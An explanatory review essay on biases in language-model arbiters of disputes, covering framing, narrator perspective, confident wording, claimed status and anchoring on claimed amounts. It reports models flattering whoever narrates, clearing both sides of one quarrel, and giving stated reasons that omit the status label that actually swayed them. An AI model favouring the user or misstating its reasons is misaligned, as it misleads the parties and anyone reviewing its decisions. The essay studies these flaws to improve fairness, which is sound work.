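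The benchmark in *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) includes 200 personal stories that a model must assign to an area of law, and 94 items of evidence that it must classify under the hearsay rule, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. In one story, somebody wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed. The right category is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". The question might be "Is this a courts question?", "This is not a courts question, correct?" or "Is this a consumer question?" Some versions also add a premise that points towards one answer, which goes beyond equivalence framing.

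Kim and colleagues tested nine open models and pooled the results for law, finance and medicine. The models averaged between 52% and 61% accuracy on yes/no questions, but no model answered all versions of even one item correctly. They present this as evidence that a model can have good average accuracy and almost no robustness.

The yes/no results only weakly support that claim. The right answer is yes in half the versions, so a model that always said yes would score 50%, and 52–61% is not good accuracy. The standard for robustness is also very demanding. Each legal item has about 60 yes/no versions, and a model with an independent 95% chance of getting each one right would get all 60 right only about 5% of the time. Some versions are also ambiguous, because a "no" in reply to "This isn't a courts question, right?" can mean "no, it isn't".

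The multiple-choice results are more informative, since guessing would score only 25%. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, averaged 59.7% and got every version right for 35.2% of items. Gemma 3 4B averaged 48.4% and got every version right for only 1.4%. Models scored 70–90% when the question named the right answer, 55–62% when it named none, and 48–62% when it named a wrong one. A party therefore seems to gain something by getting its preferred answer into the question, at least with models of this size. These questions are about classifying agreed facts, not deciding whose story is true.

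### Larger models and reasoning

Larger models usually do better. In each model family that Kim and colleagues tested, the larger models were more consistently right when the question named a wrong answer. In the gain and loss experiment, however, GPT-5 changed its recommendation slightly more often than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which did so in 29.2% of pairs.

Reasoning before answering also helps. When Shafiei and colleagues let models reason freely, most directional error rates fell below 30%. Models did worse when they had to put their reasoning and answer into a fixed format. They often worked out the comparison correctly but then answered with the cue word. For example, a model might correctly conclude that Person A spent less than Person B, then answer "less" when asked about Person B.

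In the voting experiment, the share choosing B rose from 5.4% to 81.1% between the two prompts in responses without visible reasoning, and from 0.3% to 25.4% in responses with it. The comparison between responses with and without reasoning is exploratory, and other differences between the models may explain part of the gap. On the law, finance and medicine questions, Kim and colleagues tested only open models, which had to answer without reasoning first, so a current arbiter may do better than those models did.

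### Using both versions

The simplest remedy is to rewrite the fact to give both probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each one-sided probability with a sentence that gave the chances of both a good outcome and no good outcome, the rate at which the recommendation changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the noise floor. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording reduced the rate only to 22.8%.

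When a party gives only one number, an arbitration service could automatically add the missing one, so that either party's sentence about the rent became "on time in 22 months and late in 2". This would be harder for "the floor had gone eleven years without new varnish", which has no missing number to add. Zhang and colleagues also point out that consistent advice can still be bad.

Another option is to ask the question both ways and compare the answers. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) did this with judge models on Korean customer-support conversations. If a verdict flips between two equivalent versions of a rule, one of the verdicts must be wrong, so the comparison exposes errors even when nobody knows the right answer. It also catches some errors that a human reviewer could miss. In one flip, the model correctly identified the relevant behaviour but applied a negated rule the wrong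 way round, so its reasons looked fine. The comparison does not catch a model that is wrong both times.

Asking about both a claim and its opposite can also cancel a model's lean towards yes or no. Suppose the model would call the claim true with probability *t* if it had no lean, and the lean adds *b* to the probability of a yes. It then answers yes to the claim with probability *t* + *b* and no to the opposite claim with probability *t* − *b*, and the average of the two is *t*. If *t* is 60% and *b* is −20 points (a lean towards no), the two probabilities are 40% and 80%, which average to 60%. This works only if the lean is equally strong under both wordings, and the results on negation give some reason to doubt that it is.

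*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) has the model answer a question, rephrase the question in the opposite frame, write a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revise its first answer. This takes four model calls per question. On BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, the method reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by an average of 92% across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

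That figure probably overstates how much the method would help an arbiter. On a second benchmark, about harmful responses to prompts involving stereotypes, the difference for Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points. The BBQ questions that Lim and colleagues used also lack the information needed for an answer, so "unknown" is always correct, and a method that merely made models more cautious would do well on them. In a dispute, the same caution would favour the party without the burden of proof.

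## Whose point of view the account takes

A tenant and her landlord have the same messages about a leak under the sink on their phones. If the tenant copies them into her account, her own messages may be labeled "Me" and the landlord's labeled with his name. If the landlord copies them into his account, the labels may be reversed. Only the labels differ, so an arbiter should reach the same view of who handled the leak badly from either copy.

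### One username replaced by "Me"

Farzi, Dietz and Carton tested almost exactly this in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*. They used quarrels between editors on Wikipedia's discussion pages, in which human annotators had marked the personal attacks. They kept only conversations with a single attack, which always came in the last message, so each conversation had one known attacker. The conversations averaged about three speakers.

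Farzi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini and three small open models on whether a conversation ended in a personal attack, who made it, or whose behaviour was more problematic. In the neutral version of each prompt, all speakers appeared under their usernames. The other versions replaced one speaker's username with "Me" in the transcript and in the list of possible answers, and changed nothing else. The researchers also ran every version with the attack removed, leaving only the conversation that led up to it.

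The table shows how often the models named the attacker or, in the last two rows, reported an attack. Random guessing would name the attacker 36.1% of the time.

| Question | Attack shown | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Someone else is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | Yes | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | No | 48.2% | 38.3% | 54.8% |
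| Who made the attack? | Yes | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Who made the attack? | No | 46.3% | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| Was there an attack? | Yes | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Was there an attack? | No | 29.7% | 29.9% | 29.4% |

The gap in blame between the last two columns is 12 points when the attack is shown and 16.5 points when it is hidden. Even in conversations where the attack was visible and the model had recognised it, blame on the attacker fell from 67.7% to 57.7% when the attacker became "Me", so overlooking the attack doesn't explain the gap.

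Farzi and colleagues also report that when the attacker was "Me" and the attack was hidden, 40.6% of the judgments that had blamed the attacker under neutral labels no longer did so. With the attack shown, the figure was 26.8%. Both figures probably overstate the effect, because they count changes in only one direction and some of those changes are noise. On the yes/no question about a hidden attack, 17.1% of the "yes" answers changed in the same way, even though the overall share of "yes" answers did not fall. The drops of 8.2 and 9.9 points in the table are more reliable.

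The effect also varied a lot between models. When the attack was shown, blame on the attacker fell by 19.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.2 for Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 3.1 for Mistral 7B and 2.1 for GPT-4.1 mini. The confidence intervals for GPT-4.1 mini's two figures overlap, so it may not have this bias. That makes it hard to accept the paper's suggestion that models trained to follow instructions generally have the bias.

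### Why detection held steady

Whether an attack happened is a fact that a model can check against the text, while blame is a matter of judgement. This difference can explain only part of the results. The yes/no answers did not change even when the attack was hidden and there was nothing to check. The answers about who made the attack did change, although that question is just as factual.

The form of the answer may matter more. A model can say that an attack occurred without accusing anyone, whereas the other two questions offer "Me" as a possible culprit. A yes-or-no question about whether a particular speaker made the attack would help separate the two explanations. Answers about blame probably changed most because more than one is defensible, so a weak influence is enough to change them.

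Labeling someone other than the attacker "Me" seemed to make the models more accurate, but mainly in small groups. In two-person conversations with the attack shown, models identified the attacker 13.1 points more often than under neutral labels. With six speakers, the gain disappeared. Farzi and colleagues conclude that the models were avoiding "Me" as an answer, which leaves only the right answer when there are two speakers. A deposit dispute also has only two parties, so a model that avoids blaming one party will blame the other.

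### Retelling everyday disputes

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a larger experiment that changed more of the text. It used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. A model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) then made 129,156 judgments, each finding the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one at fault, or answering that more information was needed.

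Changing the point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts. Surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, flipped 7.5%, which is within the noise floor, which ranged from about 4% for GPT-4.1 to 13% for DeepSeek V3.

Much of that 24.3% may have little to do with viewpoint, because it combines two kinds of rewriting. One put the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person", which flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the first person and only removed traces of Reddit, so that the forum's usual question became "Am I at fault?", but it still flipped 21.3%. The judging models also received different instructions and verdict labels for each version. Switching to the third person therefore seems to have added only about six percentage points. Neither rewrite told the story from the other party's side, so this experiment can't show how much a party gains by being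 the narrator.

### What narrators say about themselves

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added single sentences meant to help or hurt the narrator. These additions flipped 10.8% of verdicts, not far above the average noise floor of 8.3%, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their number.

Sentences meant to weaken the narrator's case pushed verdicts against the narrator. Reported disapproval ("Most people I talked to say I overreacted") had the largest effect, raising the narrator's blame by 4.3 percentage points. Admitting a pattern ("This isn't the first time I've reacted this way") and expressing guilt had smaller effects.

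The sentences meant to help the narrator were much less reliable. The most effective was an accusation that the other person had "done this kind of thing before". But "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts that the narrator alone was at fault by 1.9 points. Across all three kinds of these sentences, 1,404 verdicts moved from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 938 moved the other way.

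In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. At first, three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the post ended with a statement that he wasn't in the wrong, instead of a question about whether he was, three of the four found him at fault, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic".

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. An admission is strong evidence, because people seldom admit to a bad habit they don't have. A claim of innocence should have almost no effect, since nearly every party makes one. The experiment's design may partly explain why self-defence backfired. The rewriting model was instructed to remove any statement that conflicted with the new sentence, and in one example it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Some narrators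 may have been judged less favourably because they no longer sounded sorry.

The landlord would probably do better to write that the tenant has always been careless than to insist on his own innocence, although an arbiter can't check either statement.

### The form of the verdict

How the researchers asked for a verdict mattered at least as much as how the story was worded. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Sending only the post, with no instructions, changed 55.0%.

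When models had to choose a verdict first, they found the narrator alone at fault in 38.2% of cases, compared with 9.2% when they received only the post. A list of verdicts puts the model in the role of a judge. Without one, the post reads like a request for advice, and the models mostly replied with sympathy and practical suggestions. Part of the drop probably comes from how the verdicts were measured. Another model converted the free-form replies into verdicts, and in a validation sample it labelled 40% of them as giving no verdict, compared with 15–19% for human raters.

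A party who tries out an account in an ordinary chat will therefore probably get a more favorable answer than an arbiter with a fixed list of findings would give. Anyone testing an arbiter for narrator bias should use the format the arbiter will use in practice.

Verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases. Edits to the post flipped 54.0% of verdicts that no one was at fault, and flipped verdicts that everyone was at fault almost as often. They flipped 29.8% of verdicts against the narrator and only 8.9% of those against the other party. In a close case, a small change is enough to flip the verdict, and edits were most likely to do so on posts where a model's verdict already varied between repeat runs. Some of the flips reflect this variation, which is higher in close cases even without edits. But parties have good reason to settle a dispute with an obvious answer, so an arbiter presumably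 sees a disproportionate number of close ones.

### Clearing both sides of the same quarrel

Another way to measure the narrator's advantage is to have a model judge each side's account separately. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's point of view. Eleven models then judged both versions in separate prompts. On average, they found both narrators not at fault in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

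Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 of the pairs. They reached each model both through its programming interface, which an arbitration service would probably use, and through the consumer app. These are the shares of pairs in which the model cleared both narrators:

| Model | Programming interface | Consumer app |
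|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The problem persists in newer models. If two people each take their quarrel to the same app, it may well tell both of them that they are in the right.

Some of these double acquittals occur because the retold stories omit details. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of them had lost important details. Using only faithful versions lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. If the retelling leaves out what the narrator did wrong, a model that clears the narrator has judged correctly from what it read. Real parties leave out such details too, so the full set may reflect what happens in practice, but it doesn't separate the effect of viewpoint from that of selective disclosure.

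### Why narrators have an advantage

Developers may have trained the models to please whoever is talking to them. Companies train models partly on people's choices between pairs of replies, and Cheng and colleagues found that the preferred replies to requests for advice were a little more likely to validate the user's feelings (38% against 33%). Such training would also explain why three of the four consumer apps cleared both sides more often, if the companies instruct their apps to be warm. Klem and Peters could not determine the cause.

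But pleasing the user can't be the whole explanation. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the paired stories in the third person, GPT-4o became much less comforting, validating both sides in 29% of pairs instead of 69%. Yet the share of pairs in which it cleared both main characters fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's share did not fall at all. Much of the advantage in these stories seems to come from what the account includes and whom it centres on. That can't explain the "Me" experiment, where the text was otherwise identical.

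Another possible explanation is a skew in the training data. Farzi and colleagues point out that in collections of posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the narrator is less often at fault than the other people in the story. A model trained on many such posts could learn to associate "I" with being in the right.

The models could also be making a reasonable inference, if people who ask an outsider about a quarrel are more often in the right. Suppose 70% of them are, and the account gives no other clue. The best answer to every account is then "not at fault", so a rational judge would clear both sides of every quarrel. This inference doesn't hold in arbitration, because both parties have to give an account whether or not they are in the right.

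Some fairly simple experiments could tell these explanations apart:

- Run the "Me" test on a model before and after it is trained on human preferences. A skew in the original data should show up in both versions, while a habit of pleasing the user should appear mainly in the second.
- Keep the story but change who the user is. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) has a suitable design, in which two people bet on rival answers to a factual question and are either the user and a friend or two friends of the user. If the advantage exists only when the user is one of the two, the model is favouring the user.
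- Tell the model that a coin toss decided whose version it would read. A model that was drawing a reasonable inference should stop favouring the narrator.

The "Me" experiment also needs a control with another unusual label, such as "Speaker", because the models may avoid "Me" only because it looks out of place in a list of usernames.

### Both accounts in one prompt

An arbiter normally reads both accounts together, which removes part of the problem, because it can't find both that the tenant made the scratch and that she didn't. If both parties write "I", the arbiter has more than one narrator, and neither party is the user if a service writes the prompt.

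The advantage can return if the landlord writes "I" while the tenant's lawyer writes "the tenant", if only one side files messages labelled "Me", or if one party runs the model. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for the last case. Each prompt contains both parties' stories of one of 60 disputes. The test varies which party is "me" and which story comes first, for a total of 240 prompts. If a model's support shifts with the "me" label, the model is biased towards the user. When the two models in the study could query a copy of themselves that was not told which side the user was on, both mostly followed the copy's answer.

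An arbitration service could get much of the same benefit by replacing every name, "I" and "Me" with "the landlord" or "the tenant" in both accounts and all the exhibits, then running the case in both orders. Having a model retell the accounts would be riskier because it could lose details, as the retold Reddit stories did.

The second account also adds facts that the first left out. Experiments on one-sided and two-sided argument in legal cases test how much that helps.

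## Confident wording, claimed authority and inflated figures

A party can also overstate the facts it chooses to tell. The tenant in the deposit case remembers the landlord saying that the flat was clean apart from the oven (fact 8). She can write "I think he said it was clean" or "He definitely said it was clean". The landlord can introduce himself as an experienced property manager and ask to keep 1,200 euros when a fair charge would be 200.

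### Answers that admit doubt

Phrases such as "certainly" and "I'm not sure" show how confident a speaker is without changing what they assert. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) calls expressions of certainty *strengtheners* and expressions of doubt *weakeners*. Its benchmark, EMBER, tests whether either kind affects how a model judges answers.

The first part has 2,000 items. The judge reads a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, then decides whether the candidate is correct. GPT-4o added common expressions of certainty (strengtheners) or uncertainty (weakeners) to the candidates, and people checked the results. As the judge, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in plain wording, 91.2% with a strengthener and 73.7% with a weakener. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% in plain wording to 47.8% with a weakener. GPT-4-turbo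 was an exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers.

The weakeners turned 19.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts from right to wrong and only 0.4% from wrong to right, so noise doesn't explain its drop in accuracy. A better objection is that some weakeners are close to refusals. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a strict marker might reasonably reject it. However, in a sample of 100 questions, human judges were about as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain ones (87.3%).

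The second part is more like a dispute, because the judge has to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both answers were worded plainly, and 88.3% when only the right answer had a weakener. When only the wrong answer had a strengthener, accuracy rose to 95.1%. For these models, the best wording was usually a plain statement that didn't mention certainty.

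Newer models still penalise hedging. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, once in confident and once in cautious language. Six models then reviewed both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. The figures were 20% and 8% for GPT-5.5, and 36% and 27% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

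These differences could change decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious one. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 15.1% and 10.1%. Much of that is probably noise, because its scores for an identical paper varied more than twice as much between runs as the other two models' scores did.

Most of the effect came from the hedges. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions without changing the surrounding text, scores fell in all three models they tested. Adding emphatic words to the cautious versions did not reliably raise scores. However, the cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, against 1.5 in the originals, so a party who writes "I think" once or twice would presumably lose much less.

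Two other experiments also found that language models favour confident wording. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated hedged and confident versions of job interviews with the same technical content. It found at least basic competence in 2 of the 11 hedged interviews and 7 of the 11 confident ones. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that more assertive wording moved judges' verdicts towards the assertive candidate by about 4 to 11 percentage points under a baseline prompt. One alternative prompting method cut this shift to 2 points or less, while another raised it to between 8 and 14.

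### When a confident party turns out to be wrong

Hedging also tends to make witness reports less credible, according to a 1978 study by Erickson and colleagues cited in *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (Kreiss, Wang and Potts, 2020). The paper also cites later work in which hedging made scientists and journalists more trustworthy, so the effect depends on who is speaking.

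However, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007) that an error damages a witness's credibility more when the witness was confident about it than when they were unsure. After an error, a less confident witness may even be more credible than a confident one. People seem to judge witnesses by how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and a confident mistake suggests a poor match.

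Within a single dispute, an arbiter can discover such a mistake only if something in the file exposes it. If the tenant writes that she is "absolutely certain" the scratch was there when she moved in, the report she signed counts against her. A human arbiter might then give less weight to her equally certain memory of what the landlord said about the flat. It is unclear whether a model would, because the experiments above tested how confidence affects the judgment of an answer or a paper and did not test how an error affects a party's other claims. A researcher could test this by varying how confident the tenant sounds about the scratch and whether the report contradicts her, then measuring the award for cleaning.

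Even an arbiter that reacted as people do would be fairly easy to get around, because a careful party would express certainty only about things that nobody can check. A model that starts each case with a fresh prompt will also have no record of the same landlord being confidently wrong in three earlier disputes, unless the arbitration service keeps one and supplies it.

An arbiter still shouldn't ignore confidence completely. Suppose that people who remember an event correctly write "I am certain" 80% of the time and "I think" 20% of the time, while people who misremember it write each phrase half the time. "I am certain" then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and "I think" has one of 0.4. Starting from even odds, an arbiter should give the claim a probability of 62% after reading "I am certain" and 29% after reading "I think". The judges in EMBER's first part had the reference answer, so they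 had no such reason to discount hedges.

These ratios apply to people who aren't trying to win. If everyone learns that claiming certainty helps them win, everyone will write "I am certain" and the phrase will mean nothing. Some honest people also hedge out of habit or because of their language background.

When a model drafts a party's account, its hedges may reveal little about what the party remembers. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) examined 13 models on 11 sets of questions. It estimated a model's confidence in a statement by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it. Different hedges often had much the same average confidence behind them, and that average shifted from one task to another. For Qwen3-32B, the ranking of phrases by confidence had an average correlation of 0.88 between tasks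 when "no hedge" counted as a phrase, but only 0.27 without it. Whether this model hedged was therefore much more informative than which hedge it chose. Even a perfectly calibrated model would be expressing its own confidence, when the arbiter needs to know the party's.

### Labels that the reasons leave out

A party can also try to influence the judge through status. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with six judge models, 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt labelled the two writers, for example one as educated and the other as uneducated. The judge picked the better text and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

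The shift measures how much the labels changed the judge's choice. If a judge picks the first story 70% of the time when its writer is labelled "educated" and 40% when the labels are swapped, the shift is 30 points. The table gives the results for the stories and the share of written reasons that mentioned the label.

| Judge | Shift to "human" over "LLM" | Reasons that mention it | Shift to "educated" over "uneducated" | Reasons that mention it |
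|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

With only 100 pairs, the smallest shifts could be due to chance, but a 74-point shift could not. Labels usually mattered less for factual answers. For these, GPT-4o shifted 7 points towards a human writer and 18 points towards an expert, each over an unknown source, and it never mentioned either label.

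These are fairly old models, but a newer example suggests the problem remains even when the judge can investigate. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies judges that can use tools to check the work they assess. In its opening example, two judges each confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows. But one had also read a false note from an earlier "expert" screening, and it deferred to the note and marked the migration as failed.

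If the stated reasons omit the label, its influence is very hard to find on appeal. Suppose the model favours the landlord because he calls himself a certified property manager, but the reason given in the award is that his account was "more detailed and coherent". Neither the tenant nor a human arbitrator reviewing the draft would have anything to object to. A court that won't re-examine the merits would be even less likely to notice. The explanation may also change to fit the influence. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, 48% to 67% of the judges' explanations under the baseline prompt followed the cue.

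The reliable way to check whether a status label affected a decision is to remove or swap the label and run the case again several times. Searching the reasons for mentions of status is not enough, because a model can mention a label that made no difference. On the factual questions, Qwen3 235B referred to the writers' ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but swapping those labels moved its choices by only 3 points. Rerunning the case requires the same model version and the full prompt, which the losing party will rarely have. The arbitration service has both and could run the test before it issues an award.

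High status can hurt the party who has it. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models awarded plaintiffs more when the defendant was a prestigious company, from about 1.46 times as much for ChatGPT 5 Thinking to 3.07 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A landlord who presents himself as a large professional firm might therefore face a higher standard or a larger award against him.

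Expertise can be relevant, but it has to concern the disputed point. A plumber who inspected the cupboard knows more than either party about whether a slow leak made it swell, and an arbiter that ignored this would make worse decisions. Twenty years of managing property may help the landlord judge what varnishing costs, but it doesn't make him a better witness to what he said when he took back the keys. The statement "I am an expert" is itself cheap talk, so the arbiter also needs some proof, such as a licence number that it can check if it has access to a public register.

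### Anchoring on the amount claimed

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Those who had seen 10 estimated 25%, and those who had seen 65 estimated 45%, so each extra point on the wheel added about 0.36 points to the estimate on average. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after allowing for extensive publication bias.

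Anchoring also affects legal decisions. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combines 29 studies with 8,549 participants. In studies with a control group, the average effect was 0.58 standard deviations, with some signs of publication bias. Plaintiffs who claim more tend to receive more on the same evidence. In one set of experiments the paper reviews, participants set prison sentences closer to a prosecutor's demand even when they knew the demand was random.

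Researchers disagree about whether an absurd claim backfires. Bystranowski and colleagues cite two papers which argue that it damages the plaintiff's credibility and lowers the award, and two others in which even extreme claims raised awards. Actual jurors may be harder to move than people in experiments. In *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, Diamond, Murphy and colleagues (2011) studied jury deliberations in 31 cases and found that demands for pain and suffering influenced jurors less than demands based on more objective evidence. If a model behaves similarly, the landlord would gain more by inflating his claim for the floor repair, for which he has an invoice, than by asking for 200 euros for cleaning.

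No published experiment seems to have varied the amount claimed before a model arbiter while keeping the evidence the same. The closest is probably in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), where eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave a score, supposedly from an earlier evaluation, that was chosen at random from values below 4.

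Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its share of passing scores by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. The judge also saw the number of attempts in this condition, so the old score may not account for the whole drop.

It is less clear that a more extreme number has a larger effect. When GPT-4.1 scored one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27. On a creative-writing task, having an earlier score mattered, but its size made almost no difference. If arbiters respond to claims as in the creative-writing task, a party would gain little by exaggerating hugely rather than moderately.

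Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score had mixed results. The size of that score no longer affected how GPT-4.1 rated the summary, but the average rating still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 had to classify commercial messages and the prompt included a wrong label from an earlier check. The label reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% when there was no warning, but with a warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was included.

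Anchors probably have the most effect when the arbiter has low confidence. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models with low confidence followed anchors even when their own answers were accurate, while confident models could resist anchors even when wrong. A model should be confident about the total of two invoices, but it is likely to be much less confident about what share of a varnishing bill to charge when the floor was nearly due for varnishing anyway.

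### What overclaiming earns

Suppose the award in the deposit case moves 20 cents in a party's favor for every euro that party adds to its honest claim. An honest landlord would ask to keep 200 euros of the 1,200-euro deposit, an honest tenant would ask for 1,000 back, and neither can claim more than the full deposit.

| Landlord asks to keep | Tenant asks for | Award to tenant |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
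| 1,200 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 1,040 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 840 |

The landlord gains 200 euros by overclaiming, whatever the tenant does. She gains 40 by doing the same, which is not enough to cancel his gain, because he can add 1,000 euros to his honest claim and she can add only 200. If *F* is the fair award and both claim everything, the actual award is:

*F* − 0.2*F* + 0.2(1,200 − *F*) = 240 + 0.6*F*

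The two exaggerations cancel only when the fair award is 600 euros, half the deposit. Otherwise they pull the award towards that figure, which hurts whoever has the better case. In a dispute with no upper limit on claims, the distortion could be much larger, unless extreme claims backfire.

Amounts can still be informative. A plaintiff who has suffered more will usually ask for more, so some response to the claim may be rational. However, Bystranowski and colleagues cite a study in which higher claims raised awards without changing how serious people thought the harm was, which suggests that something other than this inference was at work. A good arbiter should respond more to a figure with a basis than to an arbitrary one. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) has a measure that could test this:

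anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The index is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimate rises in proportion to it. If doubling the landlord's claim increases the amount he keeps by 10%, the index is about 0.14. A researcher could calculate the index for a figure from a repairer's quote and for an unexplained figure, then subtract the second index from the first. A difference near zero would mean the model gives both figures about the same weight.

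If the landlord asks for only 50 euros for cleaning when he could have asked for 200, the arbiter has good reason to believe that cleaning cost no more than 50. To reduce anchoring without losing this information, an arbitration service could hide the claimed amounts while the model estimates each item from the invoices and photographs. It could then reveal the claims and use them only as upper limits.

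## Rewritten case facts in legal judgment prediction

In legal judgment prediction, a model reads a statement of a case's facts and predicts the outcome, such as whether a claim succeeds or whether a state has violated a human right. Researchers have tested models this way on many thousands of real court cases. Most of these statements of facts come from the courts' own judgments, so high scores don't necessarily show that a model could decide disputes well.

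### Facts written after the decision

A judge writes the facts after weighing the evidence, and often words them to explain the result. If a court had decided the deposit case, it might have written that "the tenant scratched the floor with a wardrobe" and that "the landlord failed to act on a leak for five weeks". The first statement settles a point that neither party could prove, and a reader can guess from "failed to" who loses. A model given these sentences does not have to weigh the evidence itself, which is the hardest part of an arbiter's job.

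Some studies left the verdict in the text, according to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024). Subtler hints are harder to remove. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. They used short summaries of the facts, which a model had written under instructions designed to exclude the outcome. At least one of two expert annotators still found language that gave away the result in 26% of the 1,128 test claims. A simple statistical model that used only 200 three-word phrases, such as "respondents failed to", predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who read the summaries.

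Watson and colleagues removed those phrases and retrained the model, and its performance barely fell. They take this as a sign that the model can also learn from legitimate information. That may be right, but many giveaways may have remained, because the phrases were picked by a language model that agreed with a law professor on only 53% of a sample of 30. Deleting phrases also doesn't change which facts the judge chose to mention.

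Documents from before the decision would avoid the problem, but researchers can rarely get them. Watson and colleagues cite a study of the European Court of Human Rights in which predictions got worse when models used such documents. Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of US class actions from the plaintiffs' complaints. Complaints are closer to what an arbiter reads, but they give only one side. In *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024) set out to simulate the moment when a case comes before the Supreme Court of India, but they extracted the facts from the finished judgments.

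### Starting from each side's evidence

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) proposed a task that is more like an arbiter's. The model reads the plaintiff's claims and a list of the evidence each side submitted, and predicts which facts the court will find. It then uses the predicted facts to predict whether the court will fully support, partly support or reject each claim.

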